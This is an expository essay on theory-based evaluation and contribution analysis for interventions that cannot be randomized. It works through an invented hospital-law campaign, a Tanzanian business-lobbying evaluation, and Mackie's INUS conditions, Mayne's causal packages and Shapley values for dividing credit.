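# Theory-based evaluation and contribution analysis for work that cannot be tested by randomized trials

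## Interventions that cannot be randomized and the questions evaluators ask instead

Theory-based evaluation is a family of methods for judging whether work helped bring about a result when nobody can test this with an experiment. Evaluators use these methods on lobbying campaigns, government reforms, peace-building and attempts to strengthen a single institution. They write down the steps by which the work should lead to the result, which together form the "theory", and then look for evidence that each step happened and that nothing else explains the result better. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, a guide for federal evaluators, presents this approach as a way of structuring an analysis. The evidence can come from interviews, documents, survey data or, where possible, a small experiment.

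A randomized trial is usually the first choice for answering a causal question, and evaluators use other methods mostly because a trial won't work.

### What a randomized trial needs

In a randomized trial, evaluators decide by lot which people, schools or villages get the intervention. If there are enough of them, chance spreads every other difference about evenly over the two groups, including the differences nobody thought to measure. When the treated group ends up better off by more than luck would produce, the intervention is very likely the reason, and the gap between the two averages estimates its effect. *Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations* (White and Phillips, 2012) cites a study of de-worming in Kenyan schools, where the researchers could compare groups of treated pupils with a control group.

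A randomized trial needs many units, which are whatever the evaluators assign by lot. If one of two hospitals receives a training course, any later difference between them could come from the course or from the many other ways in which they differ. The problem is most severe for work that happens only once and so has only one unit, as in White and Phillips's examples of building up a single organization and campaigning for a change in policy.

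A randomized trial also requires some units to go without the intervention. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's handbook on evaluation, rates a trial as less feasible when a policy starts nationwide on the same day, or when no equivalent group exists, as with a major infrastructure scheme. Diffuse work has the same problem, because a public argument or a new professional norm also reaches the supposedly untreated group, who read the same newspapers as everyone else.

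Finally, evaluators must be able to measure the outcome while the answer still matters. The *Magenta Book* considers a trial less suitable if the effect builds up gradually over a long period. *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (2012), a study for DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, says that some effects of programs on governance or climate change will become clear only to "policy-makers still to be born".

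People also give reasons for skipping a trial that don't hold up, and White and Phillips go through several. If it would be unethical to leave anyone untreated, evaluators can compare the new treatment with the current standard one. If a program is national and open to everybody, like a health-insurance scheme, they can often pick people at random to encourage to enroll, and compare them with the people they didn't encourage. (Where effects spill over from person to person, it may be enough to randomize whole schools or districts.)

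Evaluators disagree about whether a program's complexity makes it hard to test with a randomized trial. DFID's study team list "one primary cause and one primary effect" among the conditions under which trials work best, and infer that trials have difficulty with complicated programs. White and Phillips counter that although rural electrification may affect schooling, fertility and income by tangled routes, it is still useful to know whether there is an overall effect. They seem right on this narrow point, because randomization balances the other causes, however many there are, provided there are plenty of units. A shortage of units, or of untreated ones, is much harder to get around than complicated causes.

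### A law on hospital errors

In an invented case, a group of four people with modest funding spends two years campaigning for a law that would require hospitals to report serious errors, such as giving a patient the wrong drug or removing the wrong kidney. They write briefings, meet legislators and pass stories to reporters. At the end of the two years the law passes, and the group's funder wants to know what effect its money had.

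A randomized trial could not test this campaign. There is only one legislature, and it passed one law. No legislators were left unexposed for comparison, since the briefings and news stories reached even members who never met the group, and no hospitals were either, since the law binds every hospital in the country. The group ultimately wants fewer injured patients, which could take ten years to show. The law might even look like a failure at first, because hospitals that start reporting errors will report more of them, whether or not care is getting safer.

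The government could test the law in a trial by introducing it early in some randomly chosen regions. That would help show whether compulsory reporting makes patients safer, but it would not help the funder learn whether four people got the law passed through their briefings.

Plenty of other things might have got it passed:

- A newspaper revealed that one hospital had hidden a string of deaths, and legislators wanted to be seen doing something.
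- An election brought in a health minister who had promised such a law before the group existed.
- A patients' association with twenty times the budget had lobbied for the same thing for a decade.
- A neighboring country had passed a similar law, and its hospitals had coped.
- The hospitals dropped their opposition because they preferred a mild law now to a harsh one later.

The funder can't settle the matter by interviewing people, either. White and Phillips review several biases in how people assign credit. People credit individuals more readily than circumstances (the "fundamental error of attribution"), take credit when things go well and blame the situation when they go badly, and tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. So the legislator who sponsored the bill will probably speak generously of the campaign, and the staff will remember their briefing more vividly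 than the election. Large institutions also take credit for success and blame failure on others. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the Bank's own reviews of its lending for economic reform attributed good economic results to the policies and bad ones to the government's failure to carry them out properly.

### Four terms

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. In the hospital case, it is the same country over the same years if the group had never existed. Nobody can observe that country, which might have no reporting law, the same law three years later, or one without penalties. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) allows for such partial differences in its entry on "additionality", where a result can be additional because it would not otherwise have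 happened, or because it is larger, better or quicker than it would otherwise have been.

This kind of reasoning is much older than program evaluation. Befani's *Models of Causality and Causal Inference* traces it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases alike in everything except the suspected cause and the effect. It also cites Max Weber's question, from 1906, of how history would have gone if Bismarck had not decided to go to war in 1866. In a trial, the control group stands in for what would have happened without the intervention. There is no control group for Bismarck or the legislature, so the evaluator has to argue from whatever evidence survives.

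*Attribution* is a claim about how much of an outcome an intervention produced, compared with the counterfactual. "The campaign raised the chance of the law passing from 40% to 60%" is an attribution claim, and so is "the campaign brought the law forward by three years". An attribution claim need not give the intervention sole credit, though people often hear it that way. The OECD defines attribution more loosely, as ascribing a causal link between observed changes and a specific intervention, and also notes that the intervention need not be the only cause.

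A *contribution claim* is a claim that the intervention was one of the causes, without an estimate of how much it added. An example is "The committee needed a workable definition of a serious error to finish the bill, and took it from the group's briefing."

A *rival explanation* is an account of the outcome in which the intervention played little or no part. Anything in the list above could be a rival explanation, but none of it has to be. If the scandal was enough to produce the law by itself, it is a rival. But if the scandal made legislators want any bill at all, and the group was the only organization with a draft ready, then the scandal and the campaign worked together, and evidence that the scandal mattered doesn't show that the campaign didn't. Philosophers call a cause of this kind an INUS condition, meaning one needed part of a combination that was enough for the result. Much weak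 evaluation comes from confusing these two situations.

Contribution and attribution can also differ completely. The patients' association, for example, might have had an equally good campaign ready and shelved it when it saw the small group at work. Without the group, the law would then have passed anyway at about the same time. The group therefore added almost nothing relative to the counterfactual, even though it was involved in every step from the briefing to the vote. This is called pre-emption, and DFID's study team count it among the weaknesses of counterfactual reasoning because the comparison misses what produced the effect. That criticism is fair if the aim is to explain what happened, as a historian would, but a funder may reasonably care more that the money bought very little.

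### Whether, how and how much

An evaluator of the hospital campaign could ask whether the campaign played a part in the law's passage, how it did so, or how much difference it made. DFID's study treats these as separate questions that call for different designs, and adds a fourth, whether the same thing would work elsewhere.

Trials are good at measuring the size of a project's effect but poor at explaining how the project produced it. In *Theory-based Evaluation*, Devaux-Spatarakis retells the case of a nutrition project in Bangladesh that gave mothers advice and gave malnourished children extra food. A statistical comparison with similar children outside the project found a benefit only for the most malnourished, and the managers had no idea what to fix. Evaluators then checked the project's assumptions one by one and found, among other things, that most of the mothers didn't control what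 their children ate. Men did the food shopping and mothers-in-law usually did the cooking, so the obvious remedy was to invite them to the advice sessions too.

The UK government's handbook lists eight common theory-based methods and notes that all of them allow evaluators to attribute causality, but none gives a precise estimate of the size of an effect. White and Phillips think evaluators can roughly place the effect on a scale from no discernible impact to high impact.

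The whether question only partly avoids the counterfactual. The DFID study applies three tests to an advocacy campaign much like the invented one. The tests are whether the campaign and its surrounding circumstances together brought about the result, whether that combination was enough, and whether the circumstances would have been enough without the campaign. The last test is a counterfactual question with a yes-or-no answer instead of a number, and the shelved campaign of the patients' association shows how an evaluator can get it wrong.

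According to DFID's study team, funders usually need to know whether a program made a difference and how. The team argues that most aid programs work only in combination with other factors, so asking whether a program made a difference is more informative than asking whether it "worked". In their view, the narrow question about net effect mainly serves people who want an account of "this programme, now and under these conditions". Anyone who wants to improve the program or repeat it has to know how it operated. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat likewise makes understanding contribution the goal where an outcome has many causes.

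This advice is sensible for a funder working out what to do next with the same group, but too lenient for one choosing between groups. Half a dozen organizations could truthfully claim to have "played a part" in the hospital case. Suppose the campaign cost $500,000. If it raised the chance of the law passing by 20 percentage points, the funder paid $2.5 million per expected law. If it raised the chance by one point, the funder paid $50 million. The contribution claim is true in both cases. No method in this family will distinguish 20 points from 19, but a funder with other uses for the money needs at least a rough idea of whether the answer is nearer 20 or 1.

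### Where the methods came from

Evaluators in the United States formalized the approach in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Devaux-Spatarakis, they were responding to experiments that measured a program's effects without showing what had produced them. Huey-Tsyh Chen and Peter Rossi argued for "theory-driven evaluation" in the early 1980s, and Chen published a book on it in 1990. Carol Weiss, the other leading advocate, wrote about theory-based evaluation through the 1990s. Michael Scriven had already proposed in 1976 that evaluators identify causes roughly as detectives identify culprits, by the traces each one leaves. Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley published their realist version in 1997, and John Mayne introduced contribution analysis in 2001.

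Process tracing comes from political science, where researchers often have to explain a single war or treaty and can't collect a sample. White and Phillips rely on Alexander George and Andrew Bennett's 2005 book as their source for the method. By 2011, the charity Oxfam was using it to evaluate its campaigns.

A recurring criticism of theory-based evaluation is that evaluators who start from a program's own account of how it works may focus too much on that account and overlook other explanations, as Devaux-Spatarakis acknowledges. Several of the later methods are at least partly attempts to fix this.

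A theory of change gives an evaluator a list of steps to check. Realist evaluation explains whom a program works for and in what settings, and eliminating rival causes shortens the list of possible causes. Process tracing helps the evaluator judge how strongly a particular document or date counts for or against a causal explanation, and Bayesian updating expresses that strength as a number. Contribution analysis is a routine for assembling the evidence into one argued claim. The techniques for tracking policy influence let evaluators collect evidence while the political process is still under way.

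## Stating how an intervention is supposed to work, in theories of change and realist evaluation

An evaluator can check the steps between a campaign and its result only after someone has written them down. Program managers often have a *logic model*, a diagram with arrows between boxes for activities and outcomes. The diagram usually doesn't explain the arrows, so a *theory of change* adds an explanation, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat calls the story of what should happen in the arrows.

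### Building a theory of change

Mayne, who introduced contribution analysis, advised evaluators to begin with the barriers to change and the people who would have to act. According to BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne*, he then had them identify the main pathways and activities, and work out what each group of people would need to do differently. For that last task he borrowed a model from Susan Michie and others, in which behavior depends on capacity, opportunity and motivation. For every step, the evaluator lists the *causal link assumptions*, the events or conditions needed for that step to lead to the next.

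In the invented hospital campaign, the barrier might be that a committee wanted a bill but couldn't agree on what counted as a serious error. A theory of change could then run as follows.

| Step | Causal link assumption | What an evaluator should find if the link held |
|---|---|---|
| The group sends a briefing and committee staff read it | Staff have time, and no better source | Emails from staff asking for more detail |
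| The committee adopts the group's definition | No other definition on offer would do | The group's wording in drafts after the briefing and in none before it |
| The committee finishes the bill and the legislature passes it | A majority already wants some law | Members who recall that the definition was holding things up |
| Hospitals report their errors | Managers fear the penalties more than the embarrassment | A rise in reported errors in the first year |
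| Fewer patients get hurt | Managers study the reports and change procedures | New procedures, then fewer injuries in records kept separately from the reports |

Each row contains a prediction that could turn out false. Only the first three rows help show whether the group deserves any credit for the law. Hospitals would respond to the law in the same way whoever got it passed, so the last two rows help show whether it was worth having.

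A program can also have several routes to the same outcome. In 1972 Carol Weiss drew a diagram of a program in which teachers visit pupils' homes to improve the children's reading, and she reprinted it in *Theory-Based Evaluation: Past, Present, and Future* (1997). The visits might help teachers understand the home culture and teach in terms the children find comfortable. Parents might learn what the school expects and push harder on homework and attendance. Or a teacher might notice a health problem and refer the child for help. If reading scores rise while attendance and referrals stay flat, the evaluator can set aside attendance and referrals as explanations and look more closely at teaching and homework.

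### Bad execution or a wrong theory

When a program fails, its managers need to know whether to run it better or drop the idea. The program may have failed because staff never properly carried out the planned activities, which is an *implementation failure*, or because the activities were carried out but didn't have the expected effect, which is a *theory failure*. Weiss credits this distinction to Edward Suchman, who wrote about it in 1967. The final outcome can't show which failure occurred, so the evaluator has to examine the steps leading up to it.

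Weiss cites a 1995 evaluation by Cohen and Rice that shows both failures in a program that enlisted parents to keep adolescents off drugs. Parents were hard to recruit, which is a failure of implementation. The theory also failed, because the parents who did attend didn't believe that their children's friends used drugs, so they didn't monitor the friendships. Better recruitment would have brought in more parents who saw no reason to act. The nutrition project in Bangladesh had the same kind of theory failure, since it advised mothers who didn't control what their children ate.

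Evaluators often measure only part of what they need for this diagnosis. Weiss describes an evaluation of CATCH, an American program to improve children's diets, in which researchers compared how much of the course teachers taught, and how closely they followed the plan, with the children's knowledge of food and intentions to eat better. The program's designers expected it to work by changing psychological and social influences on the children, but the published analysis left those out. If children in the well-taught classes had not improved, the researchers would have known that some part of the theory was wrong, but they could not have identified which part.

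The distinction is also easy to misuse. Almost no program runs exactly as planned, so a committed manager can always blame a bad result on the execution rather than the theory. The only real protection is to decide in advance how much delivery counts as a fair test. If the hospital group planned forty meetings with legislators, holding six would not be a fair test of its theory, but holding thirty-five probably would.

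### What makes a theory of change good enough to test

Mayne published a list of criteria in 2019, which BetterEvaluation reproduces. Some of them concern the theory's structure:

- The results and assumptions are well defined, and few enough to follow.
- The steps come in a plausible order, with each assumption in place before the effect that depends on it.
- Each assumption is necessary for its link, or probably so, and independent of the others.

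Others concern whether anyone should believe it:

- The people involved broadly agree with it.
- Evaluators can measure at least the key results and assumptions.
- The assumptions are likely to hold, and managers are doing something about the shaky ones.
- For each link, the previous step and the assumptions together would plausibly be enough to bring about the next step.
- The effort is in proportion to the expected results.

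Requiring each condition to be necessary removes padding. "Stakeholders are engaged" appears in many theories of change, and it should be cut if the next step could happen without it. Requiring the conditions to be enough exposes missing ones. For example, a good definition is not enough to pass a bill in a legislature that has no majority for any bill.

Proportion of effort is the criterion funders most need. Four people with a briefing might change a clause, but it would take a lot of argument to connect their work to the national death rate. Long causal chains are also less likely to hold than they appear. If each of five links has an 80% chance of holding once the previous one has held, the whole chain has a 33% chance.

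A theory detailed enough to test is usually too detailed to read, so Mayne suggested writing several for the same intervention. One is a sentence or two of plain text, and another is an overview of the main pathways. Below these sit *nested* theories of change, each of which covers one pathway with its assumptions in full. The hospital group could have one for the legislature and another for the hospitals, and the evaluator could test the first without waiting ten years for the second. (Process tracers go into finer detail still, down to who did what and why that led the next person to act.)

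Evaluators may have a good theory and still not use it. Weiss and a student, Jo Birckmayer, reviewed about thirty studies with some theoretical content and found many in which the evaluators had collected no data on crucial parts of the theory. Ten years later, in *Theory-Based Evaluation: Reflections Ten Years On* (2007), Patricia Rogers thought this had become less of a problem, but she criticized many evaluators for simply asking "Did this happen?" about each box in the theory's diagram. The answers can't show that the intervention caused the outcome, because everything in the boxes can happen in the right order while something else causes it.

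### Realist evaluation

In *Realistic Evaluation*, Pawson and Tilley urged evaluators to ask for whom a program works, in what circumstances and how, instead of asking whether it works. The same program changes some people's behavior but not others', and an average over both groups does not show why.

A realist evaluator writes a set of small theories, called *context-mechanism-outcome configurations*, each about how people in a particular context will respond to the program (the *mechanism*) and what outcome that response will produce. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives an example from a program to help women stop smoking. Warnings about harm to an unborn baby may work best on women who are pregnant with their first child. Young women who aren't pregnant may ignore those warnings but respond to messages about their self-image.

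This approach rests on a view of causation that philosophers call *generative*, in which researchers have shown a cause when they can explain the process that produced the effect. In a trial, by contrast, they infer a cause from the difference between two groups. Pawson and Tilley's standard example, which Rogers recommends, is security cameras in a parking lot. The cameras might reduce car theft by helping police catch thieves and lock them up, by scaring thieves off, or by making drivers feel safer, so that more people use the lot and keep an eye on it without meaning to.

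These explanations lead to different expectations. If the cameras work by getting thieves arrested, thefts should fall after the arrests. If they work by deterrence, thefts could fall as soon as the cameras go up, even if nobody has switched them on. If they work by attracting more drivers, the lot should be busier. An evaluator who knew only that thefts had fallen by a quarter couldn't tell a town whether to buy working cameras.

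A realist evaluator first asks the people who run the program what they think it does, and for whom, and turns their answers into configurations. She then collects data, both numbers and interviews, on how different people fare under different versions of the program. Where a configuration doesn't fit the data, she revises it and repeats the process. Rogers points out that this approach makes use of variation that a conventional evaluator would treat as noise. If staff deliver a program well in one town and badly in another, for example, a realist evaluator can compare the two.

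The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat notes that realist evaluators care less than other evaluators about whether the program worked overall, so their findings are of limited use to a funder choosing between programs.

### Business lobbying in Tanzania

Between 2010 and 2015, the consultancy Coffey International Development tried the realist approach in a DFID-funded evaluation of a large lobbying program. The program, Business Environment Strengthening for Tanzania – Advocacy Component (BEST-AC), gave business associations grants and training so they could press the government for better regulation. Danish, Swedish, British and Dutch donors launched it in 2003. Its second phase ran from 2008 to 2014, cost $14.8 million, and paid for 110 advocacy projects and 49 projects to strengthen the associations.

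BEST-AC's theory of change was that stronger associations would make better proposals, the government would change its rules, and firms would then invest and hire. According to Coffey International Development's *Best-AC Longitudinal Impact Assessment Fourth Annual Report* (2014), the evaluators drew up this overarching theory themselves, years after the program began, and it didn't always match the associations' own theories. The evaluators also looked for unfunded associations to use as a comparison, but found only ones in other sectors or places. They couldn't compare before and after either, because nearly every national association had been receiving BEST-AC money since 2004.

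Irwin and Jackson (2011), in *BEST-AC Longitudinal Impact Assessment First Annual Report Executive Summary*, describe collecting yearly scores of each association's skill at advocacy, interviewing officials, and surveying about fifty member firms for each of seven case studies. The team also read minutes, reports and letters to see whether and when an association's ideas or wording had appeared in government decisions.

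The evaluators sorted the projects by type to find out which contexts favored success. Jackson and Irwin (2013), in *Types of Advocacy Projects*, distinguished three types, and Coffey International Development's *Best-AC Longitudinal Impact Assessment Fifth Annual Report* (2015) distinguished four. The findings below are in Pawson and Tilley's form, which takes some interpretation.

| Context | How officials respond | Outcome by 2015 |
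|---|---|---|
| Many agencies regulate the same firms | Each protects its fees and its role, and none can see a solution | No change on the ground |
| Sectors compete for tax relief in the yearly budget | The finance ministry trades favors between sectors and still needs the revenue | Some tax cuts, and some reversals |
| An association offers a plan for developing a whole sector | Officials come to see the plan as partly theirs | Relative success, though the government often lacks money to carry the plan out |
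| A narrow technical problem has few opponents | Officials accept practical help | Reforms such as a new process for certifying plant health |

The Tanzania Association of Tour Operators wanted a police division to protect tourists. It first asked for a new law, without success. It then persuaded the head of the police and the home affairs ministry that existing law already allowed such a division, and quickly got one. The evaluators concluded that associations are too quick to assume they need new legislation, but cautioned that laws may simply take longer than five years.

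The evaluators counted 62 reforms that the associations had won. They graded the association's responsibility as high in 31, medium in 24 and low in 7, where "high" meant that it appeared to have led the project and caused the change. BEST-AC's own responsibility was strong in only 14 of the 62, medium in 33 and low in 15. These grades rest mainly on interviews, because the documents rarely mention the associations' importance, so a grade of "high" is closer to an informed judgment than to a measurement. Still, the evaluators knew that associations exaggerate their own role, and checked minutes for the details of what the government had agreed to.

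The government often agreed to a reform and then failed to carry it out. The evaluators couldn't tell whether it had agreed cynically, whether it lacked money, or whether the associations were bad at following up. The cause mattered because a funder would want to fix poor follow-up with training, but could do little about a government that had agreed cynically.

Coffey International Development acknowledges that the evidence was good for the early links, from grants to more capable associations, and weaker for the later ones, from lobbying to policy and from policy to a better business climate. Tanzania's score on the World Bank's index of business regulation barely moved. A statistical analysis of a handful of policy changes gave mixed results, including a finding that horticultural firms became less likely to invest after they won tax relief. The survey data also varied so widely that they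 would hide the effect of almost any reform. Irwin and Jackson (2012), in *BEST-AC Longitudinal Impact Assessment Second Annual Report Executive Summary*, an unfinished draft, put average investment among fifty tour operators at 130 million Tanzanian shillings in 2011 and 16 million in 2012.

The evaluators also contradict themselves about the program's impact in the final report. They first write that they are making no claims about impact because the data are too inaccurate, which fits their evidence better than their finding a few pages later that the impact is high and justifies the program's cost.

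Jackson (2014), in *Evaluation of public policy advocacy*, argues that advocacy is no harder to evaluate than other development work. That seems right if the question is whether associations became better at lobbying, but her own team's results suggest it isn't right if the question is whether Tanzanians got more jobs.

### Theories that cannot fail

An evaluator who already knows a program's outcome can nearly always write a theory that leads to it. The evaluators in Tanzania came close to this in explaining the flat trend in the business environment. They suggested that the program had probably done more than the surveys showed, since the trend might have been downward without it. They may be right, because the associations spent much of their time fending off new taxes. But an upward trend would also have counted in the program's favor, so it's hard to see what trend would have counted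 against it.

Realist evaluators face a version of this problem that is harder to spot. When a configuration fails, they can add a condition to its context. They could say that the smoking message works on pregnant women unless their partners smoke, then that it works even on those women if the midwife is persuasive, and keep adding conditions until every case fits. In Tanzania, the evaluators distinguished four types of issue, six stages of the policy process and five kinds of association, which gives 120 possible combinations for 110 advocacy projects.

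Their categories also changed as the results came in. After 2013 they added a type for narrow technical projects that are "unlikely to be highly contested", and one of their main conclusions is that technical, uncontentious projects succeed more often, which is partly true by definition. In 2013 they listed an industry group's electricity work as a single project of "systemic change", but in 2015 they classed the group's success in getting new electricity sub-stations as technical. The new classification may be fair, and the realist cycle calls for revising categories, but an evaluator who revises a theory to fit a set of cases needs to test it on new ones.

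The finding about timing has a different weakness. Coffey International Development concludes that associations have more influence if they get involved early in making a policy, yet the largest number of successes came when the government was reviewing existing rules. Neither is strong evidence about timing, because a count of successes leaves out the attempts that failed at each stage. The evaluators also note that hearing about a policy early is a sign of good relations with officials, and those relations may explain the influence.

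To guard against these problems, evaluators can write the theory down before they know the outcome and state which findings would refute it. Rogers similarly recommends treating program theory as a source of testable hypotheses, in the spirit of Karl Popper. Reviews of finished realist evaluations can show how often evaluators do this.

### What counts as a mechanism

"Mechanism," Pawson and Tilley's key term, has no settled meaning. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defines it in one place as a causal process that lets a program produce results, and in another as whatever about the intervention triggers change. Weiss insists that a mechanism is never the activity itself. If counseling on contraception leads to fewer pregnancies, the mechanism might be what women learned, or it might be that the program weakened a taboo just by existing, in which case the quality of the counseling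 hardly matters.

In Tanzania, Irwin and Jackson treated the associations' influencing tactics as mechanisms. By Weiss's definition, lobbying members of parliament or holding social events for officials are activities, and the mechanism is whatever makes an official act differently. The team did sometimes identify a mechanism in this sense. *Advocacy Research and Policy Proposal Papers* (Jackson and Irwin, 2013) suggests that research helps associations get access to officials because officials are short of data and will talk to anyone who can supply it. If so, research should help less in a ministry with good statistics of its own, which an evaluator could check.

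The choice of definition affects what evaluators learn. The team said in its final report that it couldn't link individual tactics to success. If it had asked officials more about their reasons, it might have found that several tactics, when they worked, worked in the same way. Weiss's definition is more useful, and it fits Pawson and Tilley's own examples.

### Stufflebeam's objection

In a 2001 review of the whole range of evaluation methods, Daniel Stufflebeam found little to recommend theory-based evaluation. He wrote that "doing it right is usually not feasible" and that failed attempts could do harm. A proper test needs a good theory of how people behave, and an evaluator with a few months and a modest budget is unlikely to produce one. If she tests a bad theory, her results may mislead readers.

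Considerable evidence supports his view. Weiss, who championed the approach, called many of the theories in use simplistic or wrong. Ten years later, Rogers still found health programs based on the discredited idea that giving people information changes their attitudes and then their behavior.

Rogers replies that evaluators can improve a weak theory without inventing a new one. They can borrow from existing research, ask the program's clients how they think it works, and test competing explanations against the data. She cites evaluators at Johns Hopkins University who replaced the information-first model with better ones, and a study in which researchers compared the usefulness of four theories of health behavior.

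This shows that good work is possible, but Stufflebeam's claim was about what usually happens. Her examples also come from health promotion, where psychologists have spent decades testing theories on many similar programs. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of how a briefing changes a legislator's mind, so his objection has more force for campaigns than for the programs Rogers was discussing. Evaluators of campaigns still have reason to state a theory, because anyone who credits a campaign with a law is already relying on one, and an explicit theory is easier to criticize.

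### Combining realist evaluation with trials

Evaluators disagree about whether someone can do realist evaluation inside a randomized trial. Thomas Cook argued in 2000 that evaluators need not choose between experiments and program theory, because a theory can help researchers design a better experiment. In 2012 Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed "realist" trials of public health programs, in which researchers would randomize the program, measure the steps between the program and its outcomes, and compare effects across settings. Bruno Marchal and colleagues, Pawson among them, replied the next year that the phrase was an oxymoron, because randomization evens out the differences between people and places that a realist wants to study.

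The objection is sound against a trial that yields only one average, but much weaker against the kind that Bonell proposed. If researchers write down their configurations beforehand and recruit enough people in each context, they can see whether the program works where the theory predicts. They can't, however, assign the contexts at random. A stop-smoking program might help pregnant women more than others because they are pregnant or because they see a midwife every few weeks, and randomizing the program won't show which.

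### One-off events

A realist evaluator learns by comparing cases, so a single law is hard to evaluate this way. Any configuration the evaluator writes for the hospital campaign will fit, because there are no other cases to test it against.

She can get some variation by comparing the many legislators the group met, who didn't all respond alike. If the briefing worked by saving busy legislators time, those without health specialists on their staff should have relied on it most. If it worked by frightening them, those whose districts contained the disgraced hospital should have relied on it most. This comparison would test the two explanations, and in the next campaign the group could even choose at random which legislators get a briefing first. But it would only explain why individual legislators came to support the law, which might have passed without them.

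The other option is to borrow findings from other evaluations. Weiss suggested that evaluators choose one or two assumptions that many programs share and test them across many evaluations. The Tanzanian program could contribute to this because it included 110 projects. An evaluator of the hospital campaign could take from it the hypothesis that officials give way more easily on technical wording than on new powers, and check whether the committee behaved that way. She would be using the realists' findings without doing a realist evaluation of her own. She would still need evidence from the case itself to show that this briefing changed this bill.

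## What it means to be one cause among many

Suppose the evaluator finds good evidence that the committee took its definition of a serious error from the group's briefing. The bill also needed a sponsor, a majority and perhaps a scandal to make it urgent, so the briefing can't be the only cause of the law. Whether it was a cause at all depends on what "cause" means. Mayne adapted his definition from the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

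### A short circuit and a house fire

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. They mean that the short circuit, the flammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to start the fire, and that the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient by itself either, because the house would not have caught fire without the flammable material, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

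Mackie called this kind of cause an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of an outcome P when

**P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y,**

and neither A nor X is enough by itself. For the fire, A is the short circuit, X is the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and Y covers the oil stove and every other way the house could have caught fire.

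The formula lists the ways an outcome can come about. Someone who says that A caused P on one particular occasion is, according to Mackie, usually making four claims:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of P. ("At least" lets in stronger causes, such as one that is enough by itself.)
2. A was present.
3. The other conditions in its package, X, were present too.
4. No other sufficient package was present, unless A was part of that one as well.

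The fourth claim is the reason fire investigators check the stove. Mackie illustrates the exception to it with a cricket team whose wicket-keeper, also a good batsman, gets injured. The team loses because he can't bat and because his substitute drops a vital catch. Either would have been enough to lose the match, but the injury led to both, so it still caused the defeat.

People can make these claims without being able to list everything in X and Y. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who it is.

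Mackie kept the idea in his 1974 book, *The Cement of the Universe*. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) gives the book's version with "non-redundant" in place of "necessary", which is more accurate. Another short circuit might have had the same effect, so this one was necessary only in the sense that the other conditions in the package were not sufficient without it.

### Causal packages

Mayne began with a practical problem, how to get more use out of monitoring data. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) describes his theoretical work as largely retroactive. In a brief, *Making causal claims*, Mayne (2012) took up Mackie's idea and called an intervention a "contributory cause" if it was a necessary part of a package of factors that were together sufficient for the result.

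A *causal package* is the intervention plus the supporting conditions it relies on. One of Mayne's examples is a program that trains teachers in order to improve girls' results at school. The training helps only if teachers are willing to use it, parents support their daughters' schooling, the girls can get to school, and the school has room for them. These conditions are the causal link assumptions of a theory of change, so anyone who writes a theory of change is already proposing a causal package.

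Mayne's definition includes Mackie's first three claims but leaves out the fourth. Under this definition, an intervention that is a necessary part of one sufficient package counts as a contributory cause even if a second sufficient package is also present.

Mayne's definition never included Mackie's fourth claim, but his procedure partly made up for this. According to Nielsen and Lemire, his 2011 criteria for inferring a cause included accounting for other influences and disproving alternative explanations. An evaluator who disproved every alternative would have established the fourth claim. But Mayne seems to have relied on that claim less over time. *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2019) argues that external causal factors play only a "limited role" in arriving at a contribution claim.

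The DFID study's third test for an advocacy campaign is whether the circumstances would have been enough without the campaign. This test can restore the clause, but only if "the circumstances" means everything that was going on, not just the supporting conditions in the campaign's own package.

### Three groups and one law

The missing clause matters most when several organizations work toward the same result. Suppose the small group, the patients' association and a nurses' union all campaigned for the hospital law, and it passed. Perhaps the legislature would have passed it only if all three campaigned, or perhaps any two would have been enough.

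Suppose three groups campaigned for a law that passed. If the law needed all three, each group has a counterfactual impact of 100%, since removing any one of them would have stopped it. Their impacts add up to 300%. If any two were enough, each group's impact is zero, because the law would have passed with the other two. Their impacts then add up to zero, even though the law would not have passed without the campaigns.

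In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing credit so that the shares always add up to 100%. To apply it to the campaign, we list every order in which the groups could join one at a time. In each order, the group whose arrival gets the law passed receives all the credit. A group's *Shapley value* is its average credit across all the orders. Three groups can join in six orders. If the law needs all three, the third group to join gets the credit, and if any two are enough, the second does. Each group is third in two of the six orders and second in two, so its Shapley value is one third in both cases.

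By Mackie's test, all three groups are causes if the law needed all three. If any two were enough, each pair was a sufficient package. The association and the union made up a package that didn't include the small group, and that package was present, so the small group fails the fourth claim. The other two groups fail for the same reason, so by the same test no single group caused the law.

Mackie was comfortable with results like this. When two bullets pass through a man's heart at once, or lightning and a cigarette butt hit the same straw together, he thought people would hesitate to call either one the cause, but that we are free to adopt a rule that counts both as causes.

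Under Mayne's definition, whether a group contributed depends on which groups the evaluator puts in the package. If she pairs the small group with the association, the pair was sufficient and the small group was a necessary part of it, so the small group contributed. If she puts all three groups in one package, none of them was necessary to it, so none contributed.

| Measure | The law needed all three groups | Any two groups were enough |
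|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 100% each, 300% in total | 0% each, 0% in total |
| Shapley value | One third each | One third each |
| Mackie's four claims | Every group is a cause | No group is a cause |
| Mayne's definition | Every group contributed | Every group contributed if the package is a pair, and none did if it is all three |

Counterfactual impact is the right measure for a single funder when the others will carry on whatever it does, but it misleads funders when several use it at once. Suppose three funders each pay $500,000 to support a different group, and the law is worth $1 million. If the law needs all three groups, each funder can report that its $500,000 produced a $1 million law, although together they paid $1.5 million. If any two groups are enough, each funder can correctly conclude that its money made no difference and pull out, but if they all do so, the law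 won't pass.

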